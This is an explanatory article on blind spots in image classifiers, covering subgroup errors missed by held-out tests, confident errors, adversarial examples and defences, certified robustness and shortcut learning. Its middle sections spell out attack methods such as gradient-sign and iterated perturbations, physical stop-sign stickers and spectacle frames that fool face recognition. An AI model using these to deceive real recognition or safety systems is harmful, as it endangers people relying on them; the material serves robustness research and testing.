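# Blind spots in machine-learning systems: how they arise, how testing finds them, and what they mean for safety assurance

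## What a blind spot is and why ordinary testing misses it

A classifier is a learned function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several categories. Classifiers sort photographs, screen X-rays, filter web pages and detect pedestrians for driver-assistance systems. A computer derives a classifier's rules from examples, and developers then measure how often its answers are right. Accuracy is often very high, but a classifier that is right 98% or 99% of the time can still fail on a whole type of input, such as one breed of dog or one X-ray view, and assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Researchers call such a type of input a blind spot. All classifiers make errors, but those in a blind spot share a pattern, and the usual test barely reveals them.

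### How developers train and test a classifier

Training starts from examples with known answers, such as several thousand photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". The classifier is a mathematical function that turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each category, using many adjustable numbers called weights. *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the usual procedure. A program feeds in a few examples, computes the outputs and the errors, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average error, and adjusts each weight slightly to match. It repeats this with many small batches until the average error stops falling. The procedure does not specify features to look for, such as noses or whiskers, and does not require the error to be low on every kind of cat.

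The training distribution is the population of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. One such population is a single hospital's X-rays from one year, which reflect that hospital's machines and mix of patients.

A function with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy on those examples doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore use a held-out test, which measures accuracy on data kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls dividing the data this way the simple trick that machine learning depends on.

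*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes a model's empirical error on such a test, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of test items, from its expected error, which is the average error over the whole population the items came from. Nobody can observe the expected error directly, but the empirical error is a fair estimate of it if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

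A textbook calculation shows how many test items are enough. For n items, the standard deviation of the measured error is at most √(0.25/n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 items. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* shows that 10,000 items therefore put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with about 95% confidence. (A stricter bound, valid for any finite sample, requires about 15,000.) The calculation holds for a single classifier that nobody chose by looking at the test results. If a team tries twenty classifiers on the same test set, it can hardly rule out that at least one received a misleading score.

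A well-run held-out test supports only a claim about average accuracy on more data of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka write any larger claim as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference, such as "this classifier will work in another hospital". The test provides only M(F), so anyone making the larger claim has to argue for A separately.

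The assumption that fails most often is that inputs in use will resemble those in the training distribution. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Some shifts do little harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that a deep neural network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably cope with similar pictures in colour. It adds that people cannot always predict which inputs will differ in a way that affects the model.

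### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a set of inputs on which a system errs far more often than its overall test score suggests, without its designers knowing. Ordinary testing misses it because these inputs make up so little of the test data that errors on them barely change the overall score.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define a blind spot of a classifier f as a coherent subset Ψ of a collection of labelled images D such that p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ), where p measures performance and D∖Ψ is the rest of D. "Coherent" means that one human-understandable concept unites the images. Without this requirement the definition would be trivial, because anyone could collect all of a classifier's errors into a set and report 0% accuracy on it. They give the example of a classifier that gets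 90% of pictures of "zebras with people" right. A search method that returned only the 10% it gets wrong could mislead users into thinking that the classifier fails on all such pictures.

Medical imaging researchers often use the term "error slice" for much the same thing as a blind spot. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) compare images that have the same correct label but differ in some attribute, and check whether the error rate is much higher when the attribute is present. The threshold for "much higher" is a choice, and for these experiments they required an accuracy gap of at least 10%. In one experiment, they deliberately built a faulty classifier for enlarged hearts by using training data in which only 2% of the images showing the condition were side views.

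A held-out test can miss such a gap when the affected inputs make up only a small share of the test set. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images show a scene at dusk, and that the classifier gets half of those wrong but only 1% of the others. It makes 50 errors at dusk and 99 elsewhere, so the developers report an accuracy of 98.5%. If its error rate at dusk were also 1%, they would report 99%. With two categories, the classifier does no better than chance at dusk, yet this lowers its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

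In general, if a subgroup makes up a share w of the test data, then

overall error = w × (error in the subgroup) + (1 − w) × (error elsewhere).

An accuracy of 98.5% is therefore compatible with a subgroup of 1.5% of the inputs on which the classifier is *always* wrong.

The half-point drop in the example, from 99% to 98.5%, is larger than the noise, since two standard deviations on 10,000 images come to about a quarter of a point at error rates this low. But nobody has the 99% figure to compare the result with. The 50 errors would be obvious if someone thought to score the 100 dusk images separately. A subgroup a tenth of that size is harder to detect even when scored separately. Five errors in ten images lower the total by only 0.05 points, well within the noise, and ten images provide little evidence for any conclusion.

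Scoring each subgroup separately helps, but it requires a record of which group each image belongs to. Liu and colleagues point out that such records are often missing in medicine, and that the method misses errors outside the groups defined beforehand. Collecting the right records is also difficult because blind spots involve errors that developers did not anticipate. Plumb and colleagues explain that developers would have to anticipate every relevant type of error to collect those records.

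A subgroup's share of the data can also change between testing and use. If the classifier in the example is used in a northern town in winter, where 30% of the images show dusk, its accuracy falls to 84.3%, even though the classifier itself has not changed. If a subgroup is missing from the test data entirely, the score does not measure performance on it. Many edge cases, which are rare but possible situations that the designers did not plan for or that the data hardly cover, are missing or nearly missing from test data. Test sets also tend to contain too little difficult material. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, which reports on a 2020 public contest to find misclassified images, notes that test sets often under-represent naturally ambiguous items.

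Whether designers learn of a blind spot once the system is in use depends on the application, as Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost explain in their 2011 workshop paper *Beat the Machine*. A bank eventually hears of a fraud that its software missed, because the customer complains. A firm that screens web pages for hate speech, to keep advertisements from appearing beside it, usually never learns which pages its system missed.

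Checking a random sample by hand is little help when the error is rare. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at less than 0.1% of web pages and imagine a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class. (They write "95% error rate", but the numbers work only for accuracy.) Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. To find that one page, reviewers have to read about 20,000 pages, including some 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier flagged. Unusual forms of hate speech are rarer still. The paper gives hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples, and notes that designers often overlooked such cases because they are rare.

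### Confident errors

A classifier normally outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, usually the highest of its category scores. Ideally the classifier is "calibrated", meaning that its confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, so 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of that time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated. It also compared several remedies, including temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence scores after training using a separate set of labelled data.

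Calibration does not remove blind spots, because it too is an average. Suppose the classifier in the dusk example gives every answer a confidence of 98.5%. Since 98.5% of its answers are right, it is almost perfectly calibrated, yet it still gets half of the dusk images wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to all its classifiers before searching for confident errors, so that poor calibration could not explain the errors it found.

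Attenberg and colleagues borrowed the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. A known unknown is a wrong answer given with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Ordinary safeguards deal with known unknowns but leave unknown unknowns in place. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a person checks a photograph only if the model's confidence is low. Many methods for choosing new training examples likewise select the least certain cases.

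"Beat the Machine" was a game for finding blind spots. Attenberg and colleagues paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit web addresses that a hate-speech or adult-content classifier would get wrong. The first version paid one cent for five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error, which other people had to confirm. It did not work well. Players waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Once the researchers added instant feedback, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of error and paid in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

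For comparison, reviewers inspected pages spread evenly over the range of confidence scores, which was standard practice. They found errors in 9% of the pages they checked for hate speech, against 27% of the players' submissions; for adult content the figures were 16% and just over 25%. These percentages don't measure the classifiers' error rates in ordinary use, because the players were looking for failures and the reviewers' sample contained more low-confidence pages than ordinary traffic does. More importantly, the players found more severe errors. In a quarter of them, the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the reviewers found were near misses. The researchers then trained a new model only on the errors the players had found, to distinguish wrongly passed pages from wrongly flagged ones. It did so with fairly high accuracy, which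 would not have been possible if the errors were unrelated.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces such patterns to gaps in the training data. In its example, the training photographs show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two categories perfectly in these photographs, and a model that relies on it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The blind spot is white dogs as a group, so finding one misclassified white dog gives testers a good idea of where to look next.

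The researchers built this case with 25,000 real pictures. A program took the test images that a classifier had confidently labelled "cat", grouped them by appearance and confidence, and checked the true labels of a fifth of them, favouring groups where it had already found errors. It sampled the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and the white cats rarely. In all four data sets, the confident errors were more concentrated than in a random grouping (entropy, a standard measure of spread, was 32–37% lower). However, "confident" meant any score above 0.65, a lenient threshold. The researchers had also created the gap themselves in three of the data sets by removing subgroups from the training data; in the fourth, they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The experiments show that gaps of this kind produce clusters of confident error, but not how many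 of the confident errors in a deployed system come from such gaps.

A weakness is a blind spot only while nobody knows about it. After it is found, the system may still make as many errors on white dogs as before, but the designers can add white dogs to the training data or, as Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest, have the system withhold its answer on such inputs.

### Where blind spots come from

The term was in use by 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) referred to the "intrinsic blind spots" of neural networks. These were tiny alterations, hardly visible to a person, that change a network's answer to a picture it had classified correctly. The altered pictures do not form a coherent group in the sense of Plumb and colleagues, but they count as blind spots here because a held-out test also gives them almost no weight.

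The table lists the main sources of blind spots. The ostrich example comes from Szegedy and colleagues, the bird example from *CB-SLICE* (2026), a paper on finding error slices automatically, and the fish example from CSET. The camera example is invented.

| Source of the blind spot | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to tiny changes | After a change to its pixels that is hard to see, a network labels a picture of something else "ostrich". |
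| Shortcuts (cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about) and hidden subgroups | A classifier labels land birds photographed against water as water birds. |
| Underspecification (one training procedure can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere) | Two models from the same training procedure have equal test scores, but only one of them works with a new type of camera. |
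| Situations absent from the data | A classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of a fish. |

The rows overlap. In the white dog case, the classifier uses colour as a shortcut, which misleads it only because the training data contains no white dogs.

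## Tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer, and the defences against them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A network with excellent accuracy on held-out test images can still have an adversarial example close to nearly every image it classifies correctly. Researchers have proposed several explanations and many defences, but most of the defences failed once someone attacked them properly.

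### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image that a network classified correctly. They chose a wrong category and looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the network give that category, while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a large network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong category (a number that is large when the output is far from that category).

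The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. One network was AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The average distortion for AlexNet was about 0.65% of the range of a pixel value.

Random changes do far less damage than deliberate ones. In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of its answers right when random noise made the digits almost unreadable to people. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

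The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were built for, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. One set of altered images fooled the first network every time and the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the changes by about two thirds raised the second network's figure to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Most of the altered images did not transfer, but too many did for the effect to be an accident of one network's training. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on their own network and use it against one they cannot inspect.

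### How an attacker computes the change

Let L(x, y) be the loss for an image x with correct category y. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit ε is a stand-in for "too small to matter to a person". Another common choice is to limit the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a few values to change a lot if the others hardly move. Most research assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss; the attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

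Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search of 2013 with a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and computing it takes about as much computation as one step of training. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known picture, a change of 0.007 per value makes the classifier label a panda a "gibbon". On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, people can see the change but can still read the digits easily. The attack raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

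One step works less well when the loss does not rise in a straight line. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for limits anywhere between 2 and 32 on the usual 0–255 scale. A limit sixteen times larger bought the attacker almost nothing, probably because a single long step overshoots. The iterated form takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

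xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalise(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any value beyond the limit back to it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this extension to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. The extension, known as projected gradient descent, became the standard attack.

An attacker can also alter the physical object instead of the image file. In a 2017 experiment, described in Communications of the ACM in 2019, a University of Michigan team put brightly coloured stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Other researchers printed patterned spectacle frames that made face-recognition software identify one researcher as a colleague in 88% of attempts. These changes are easy to see. They have to be larger than changes to an image file because they must work at different distances, at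 different angles and in different lighting. The stop-sign experiment tested only a sign classifier, whereas a car's complete control system may also use maps and several frames of video. Classifiers can also misidentify objects that nobody has tampered with, for instance when an object is in an unusual pose.

### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01 and that the attacker may change each value by 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up:

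150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6.

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016.

In a two-category classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, a shift of 6 can raise a category's probability from 5% to 95%. A shift of 0.016 would change the answer only if the two categories were already nearly tied. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap between them widens as images get larger.

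Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this near-linearity could explain adversarial examples. They moved an image steadily along the attack direction and found that the category scores changed in nearly straight lines, with wrong answers over a long continuous stretch. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' earlier guess that adversarial examples are scattered in tiny pockets, like rational numbers among the reals. Transfer also fits the linear account fairly well. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong category 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear type that gives confident answers only near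 patterns it has stored. The radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

However, a shift of 6 changes the classifier's answer only if the score was within 6 of the boundary, and the arithmetic does not explain why training should leave scores so close to it. Different training can also make networks with the same nearly linear parts much more resistant, so linear parts alone do not determine how vulnerable a network is.

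#### The geometry of many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, asked whether any classifier with a few errors must have errors close to almost every input. They built an artificial task in 500 dimensions, in which one category was points on a sphere of radius 1 and the other was points on a sphere of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack confined to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

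They also proved a bound that holds however the classifier was built. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors and n = 500, this is about 0.10. Errors are this close because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point you take as the pole. Even if all the errors sit in one cap around a pole, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to nearly every point.

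In a second experiment, Gilmer and colleagues gave a simple network weights that separated the spheres perfectly, then trained it further on a limited set of examples. Training is designed to reduce average loss, and the average loss on test data did fall. But the worst case got worse, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

The sphere bound explains less about real images. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images yet lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical image. In a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the distance was 1.3. Geometry would have allowed the errors to lie about five times as far away, so something else must have brought them closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

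#### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right category. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this condition is "non-robust". Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both raise accuracy.

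Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. For each training image, they chose a category at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that category, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels look meaningless, and a photograph of a dog might be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 95.3% for training on the true labels. Only the tiny alterations connected the training images to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the categories named in the labels.

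One objection is that the alterations might have added slight traces of what people recognise as a ship, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh did find a small effect of this kind. But in a second version, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the random labels with a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. Any visibly dog-like features then pointed to a wrong category, and the new network still got 43.7% right. Eric Wallace, another commentator, objected that the labels came from a network trained on correct data, so the new network may simply have copied that one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but reply that only non-robust features could have passed from one network to the other.

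They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used, then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly accurate under attack. This is strong evidence against blaming the network's design alone, because the design and training procedure were ordinary and only the data had changed. The account also explains transfer, because networks that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns. Across five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with images built for another network.

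Not every adversarial example relies on predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that uses none and does not transfer to other models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the predictive patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful, arguing that a truly useful feature should be enough to learn good representations from.

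In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that these patterns, which critics had treated as noise and defenders as real properties of the data, might instead be artefacts. Artefacts are regular, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. His simplest example is the Doppler effect. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes, and a listener who thinks the horn itself has changed is mistaken. But someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do. An artefact can therefore mislead people and still be useful for prediction.

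Buckner leaves open whether the patterns are artefacts or real structure that people lack the senses to detect, as most people cannot see some colours that are vivid to a bird. He suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to come from the method. Transfer between networks with similar designs is weak evidence that a pattern is real, because such networks may well share artefacts.

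Ilyas and colleagues have the best direct evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because the vulnerability changed when they changed the data. The other two accounts are still useful for narrower purposes. The linear arithmetic explains how thousands of invisible changes can add up, and the sphere result shows that even when the error rate is tiny, almost every input can be close to one the classifier gets wrong.

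### Training on attacked images

If ordinary training teaches a network to rely on fragile patterns, an obvious remedy is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. Adversarial training does this by solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the weights, S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. In practice a program attacks each batch of images using the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and then attacks afresh, because the old alterations may no longer work.

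Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with the one-step attack on MNIST. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, as expected, because the effects of random changes to the pixels tend to cancel out.

In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks against the iterated attack and got much stronger results. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the best attack known by early 2019 lowered their network's accuracy only from 98% to 88%. The defence was weaker on CIFAR-10, where a simple 20-step attack with ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, cut accuracy from 87% to less than 50%.

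Each attack step in adversarial training takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack makes training roughly eleven times as long. The method also lowers accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from the 95% that ordinary training reaches to 87%. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that adversarial training stops a network from using information that would help it classify. He added that the loss isn't necessarily bad, since the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate if people expect the network to recognise images the way they do.

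Adversarial training also protects some images better than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured each test image's distance from its five nearest training images, using a network's internal responses instead of pixels. Attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training data. They then moved images away from the training data by lowering the contrast a little and sometimes adding a grey background. Madry's MNIST network still classified about 98% of these images correctly. But the attack, which had succeeded on 9.7% of the original digits, now succeeded on between 75% and 99.95% of the altered ones, depending on the setting.

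Part of that rise is a measurement artefact, since the same ε is a relatively larger change in a fainter image. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the limit reduced in proportion to the contrast. The attack's success rate was then only 15.2% for the mildest change to the images, but still 99.95% for the strongest. Checking the images' distance from the training data would not have caught the problem, because the altered digits were hardly further away than the originals. A network can therefore stay accurate on slightly different images without staying resistant to attack. The experiments show that resistance depends on how well the training data cover the inputs, but they do not establish the paper's further claim that adversarial training cannot scale to complex images.

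### Thirteen defences that failed

Adversarial training is one of many proposed defences. Others add noise, compress the image, combine several networks or try to detect altered inputs. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences and got past all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*).

By then researchers knew that a defence must be tested with an "adaptive" attack, one designed for that defence. Nearly all of the thirteen papers had attempted this, but their attacks were poorly designed. Many papers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some maximised a quantity that was such a poor guide to success that even maximising it perfectly would not have produced a wrong answer. Others tried to attack every component of a complicated system at once, although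 only one or two mattered.

One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest responses in each layer to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient is almost useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search misses them. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image and followed it for 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also received adversarial training, and would have been safer with that alone.

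A second defence trained networks with an unusual loss function, but its evaluation used attacks based on the standard one. An attack using the right function cut accuracy to below 0.5%. A third defence combined several networks, and its reported accuracy was nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. That figure should have raised suspicion, because on a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by up to 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, leaving a classifier no better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% with changes of at most 0.031 per value.

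All but one of the teams behind these defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that nobody had shown the underlying ideas to work, not that the ideas are worthless. They also maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its automated testing tool flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to hide their gradients. The tool is useful for catching familiar mistakes, but results on known cases cannot show how it would do on a new kind of defence.

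### Robust accuracy today

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the worst alteration found within a stated limit. The search can miss adversarial examples and make the reported figure too high, so a result based on attacks is an upper bound on the true one.

Most researchers now use the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and publish results on the RobustBench leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks there for the most common test, CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. In a snapshot from March 2026, *Auto-ART* lists one of the stronger entries, from 2021, with a robust accuracy of 66.10% and an ordinary accuracy of 88.74%. The best results are higher, with Bartoldson and colleagues reporting a robust accuracy of about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment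 Studies* (2024). That is a large improvement on the 2018 figures, but about one in four of the test's small photographs is still misclassified under attack.

Scores near the top depend on large networks and a lot of extra training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent methods on a mid-sized network and reports robust accuracy of about 48–50% on CIFAR-10, with 84–86% accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the same methods reach only 22–26%.

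The figures also depend heavily on ε. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% when ε was 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. With a training method that needed less computation, robust accuracy was 40.23% at 8/255 but fell to zero at 16/255.

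The type of limit on the attacker's changes also matters. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks against attackers who could choose between several ways of measuring the size of a change, and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points in the worst case. A network trained to resist many tiny changes may still fail against a few large ones.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated limit changes the answer for a given input, however skilled the attacker. Szegedy and colleagues sketched the idea in 2013. They calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples, but the eight bounds they list multiply to about 790,000, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

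#### Randomised smoothing

A method that works for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the commonest answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning category has a probability of at least p under this noise, then no change with a Euclidean length below

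R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does the most harm when the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat surface at right angles to it. A shift of length r then lowers the probability of the right answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). With any other boundary the probability falls less, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works internally.

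In practice p is estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If all of 100 noisy copies receive the same answer, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows to about 1.9, but the network must run 100,000 times for one image. More noise also gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

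Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by first cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification checks the network itself, without relying on sampling. Given an image and a limit ε, a program either proves that the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of the original, finds one that gets a different answer, or runs out of time.

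Most of these verification programs exploit the simplicity of a network's parts. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either "on" or "off". Once the program fixes which units are on, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The programs therefore begin by working out the range of values that each unit can receive. A unit whose input must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 is always on, so the program need not consider the off case. If the input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the unit could be on or off, and the program may have to examine both cases. The estimated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so deep networks leave many units undecided.

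Katz and colleagues demonstrated Reluplex, an early verification program, in 2017 on networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLU units and only five inputs. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such programs that began in 2020, has since included image classifiers with millions of weights. At that size, however, a proof usually requires a very small limit on the change to the input, or a network trained to be easy to verify.

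#### What a certificate leaves uncovered

The guarantee covers only small changes. On a photograph with 150,528 values, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 0.003, less than one brightness step. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their values by half the range makes a change of length 8.7 or so, far outside that radius. Rotations and new camera angles usually make even larger changes, although people hardly notice some of them.

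A certificate also applies to only one image. Zhang and colleagues repeated their contrast experiment on networks trained with certified defences and obtained very similar results, so a high share of certified answers on a test set may not carry over to slightly different images. A system can compute a new certificate for each image it receives and withhold its answer when it gets none, but it must then handle the images it leaves unanswered.

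Finally, a certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is useful only if the answer was right. A classifier that confidently labels a white dog "cat" may have a valid certificate for that label. An answer can also stay the same when it should change. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that a network can give completely different images the same answer, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this than ordinary ones.

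## Misleading cues and hidden subgroups in the training data

Shortcuts, such as coat colour in the white dog example, can mislead a classifier even if no attacker has altered the image. Many of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where images contain traces of the hospital, the equipment and the treatment as well as the disease.

### Why training favours any cue that predicts the label

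In an invented task, a classifier must tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. The background is grass for 95% of the cows and sand for 95% of the camels. The classifier can also measure the animal's shape, but only roughly, so shape indicates the right animal 80% of the time, whatever the background.

At the start of training, the weights are close to zero and every answer is close to 50:50. Each step changes a weight in proportion to how consistently the change would reduce the error across the batch. The background indicates the correct answer in 95% of the images and the wrong one in 5%, a difference of 0.90. For shape, the difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the background weight at first grows one and a half times as fast as the shape weight. Once the background has made most answers right, those images produce little error, so the model learns little else from them.

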